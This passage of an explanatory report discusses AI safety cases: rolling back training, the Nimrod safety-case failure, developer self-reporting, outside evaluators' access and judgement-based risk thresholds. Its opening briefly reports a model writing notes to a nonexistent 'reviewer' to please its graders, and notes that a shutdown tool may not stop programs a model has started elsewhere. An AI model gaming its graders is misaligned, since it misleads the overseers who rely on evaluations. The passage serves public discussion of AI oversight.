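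Rollback is easiest during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its graders. Anthropic discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier version. After release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded or information the model has already given them. Similarly, Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but it would not necessarily stop a program the model has already started elsewhere.

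Learning from failures therefore makes sense only when people can tolerate the first few. The shop can apologise for ten abusive replies and fix the cause. OpenAI's framework also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, and for those the evidence has to come before release.

### Safety cases as advocacy

People who want to use a system may collect only evidence that supports what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that leaking fuel had probably met a hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades. The aircraft's safety case should have exposed this danger. The people responsible for it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems,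 the main contractor, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases". OpenAI's dissent reports address the same problem, although the dissenter works for the company. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. He wrote in a statement that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that fixing this requires changing their culture, not just particular rules or laws. thezvi, who quotes the statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees, because people determined to get round a rule can always find a way.

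Most of the evidence also comes from the developer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency of Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside assessors can help if they have enough access and freedom to publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, though they can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

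OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on more limited terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. One assessor, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Both companies still choose their own assessors, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way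 to fund assessors.

The third criticism is that developers set their thresholds by judgement. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability partly by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Companies can reach different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in August OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Outsiders had no common standard for deciding between them.

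Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours is also a choice, but a written threshold at least lets outsiders see when a company changes it. Developers can also act cautiously when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly having critical hacking abilities because it "cannot rule out" them, and confirmed weeks later that Astra had them. But delay costs the developer money, while much of the risk falls on other people. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that how long and thorough such efforts are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.
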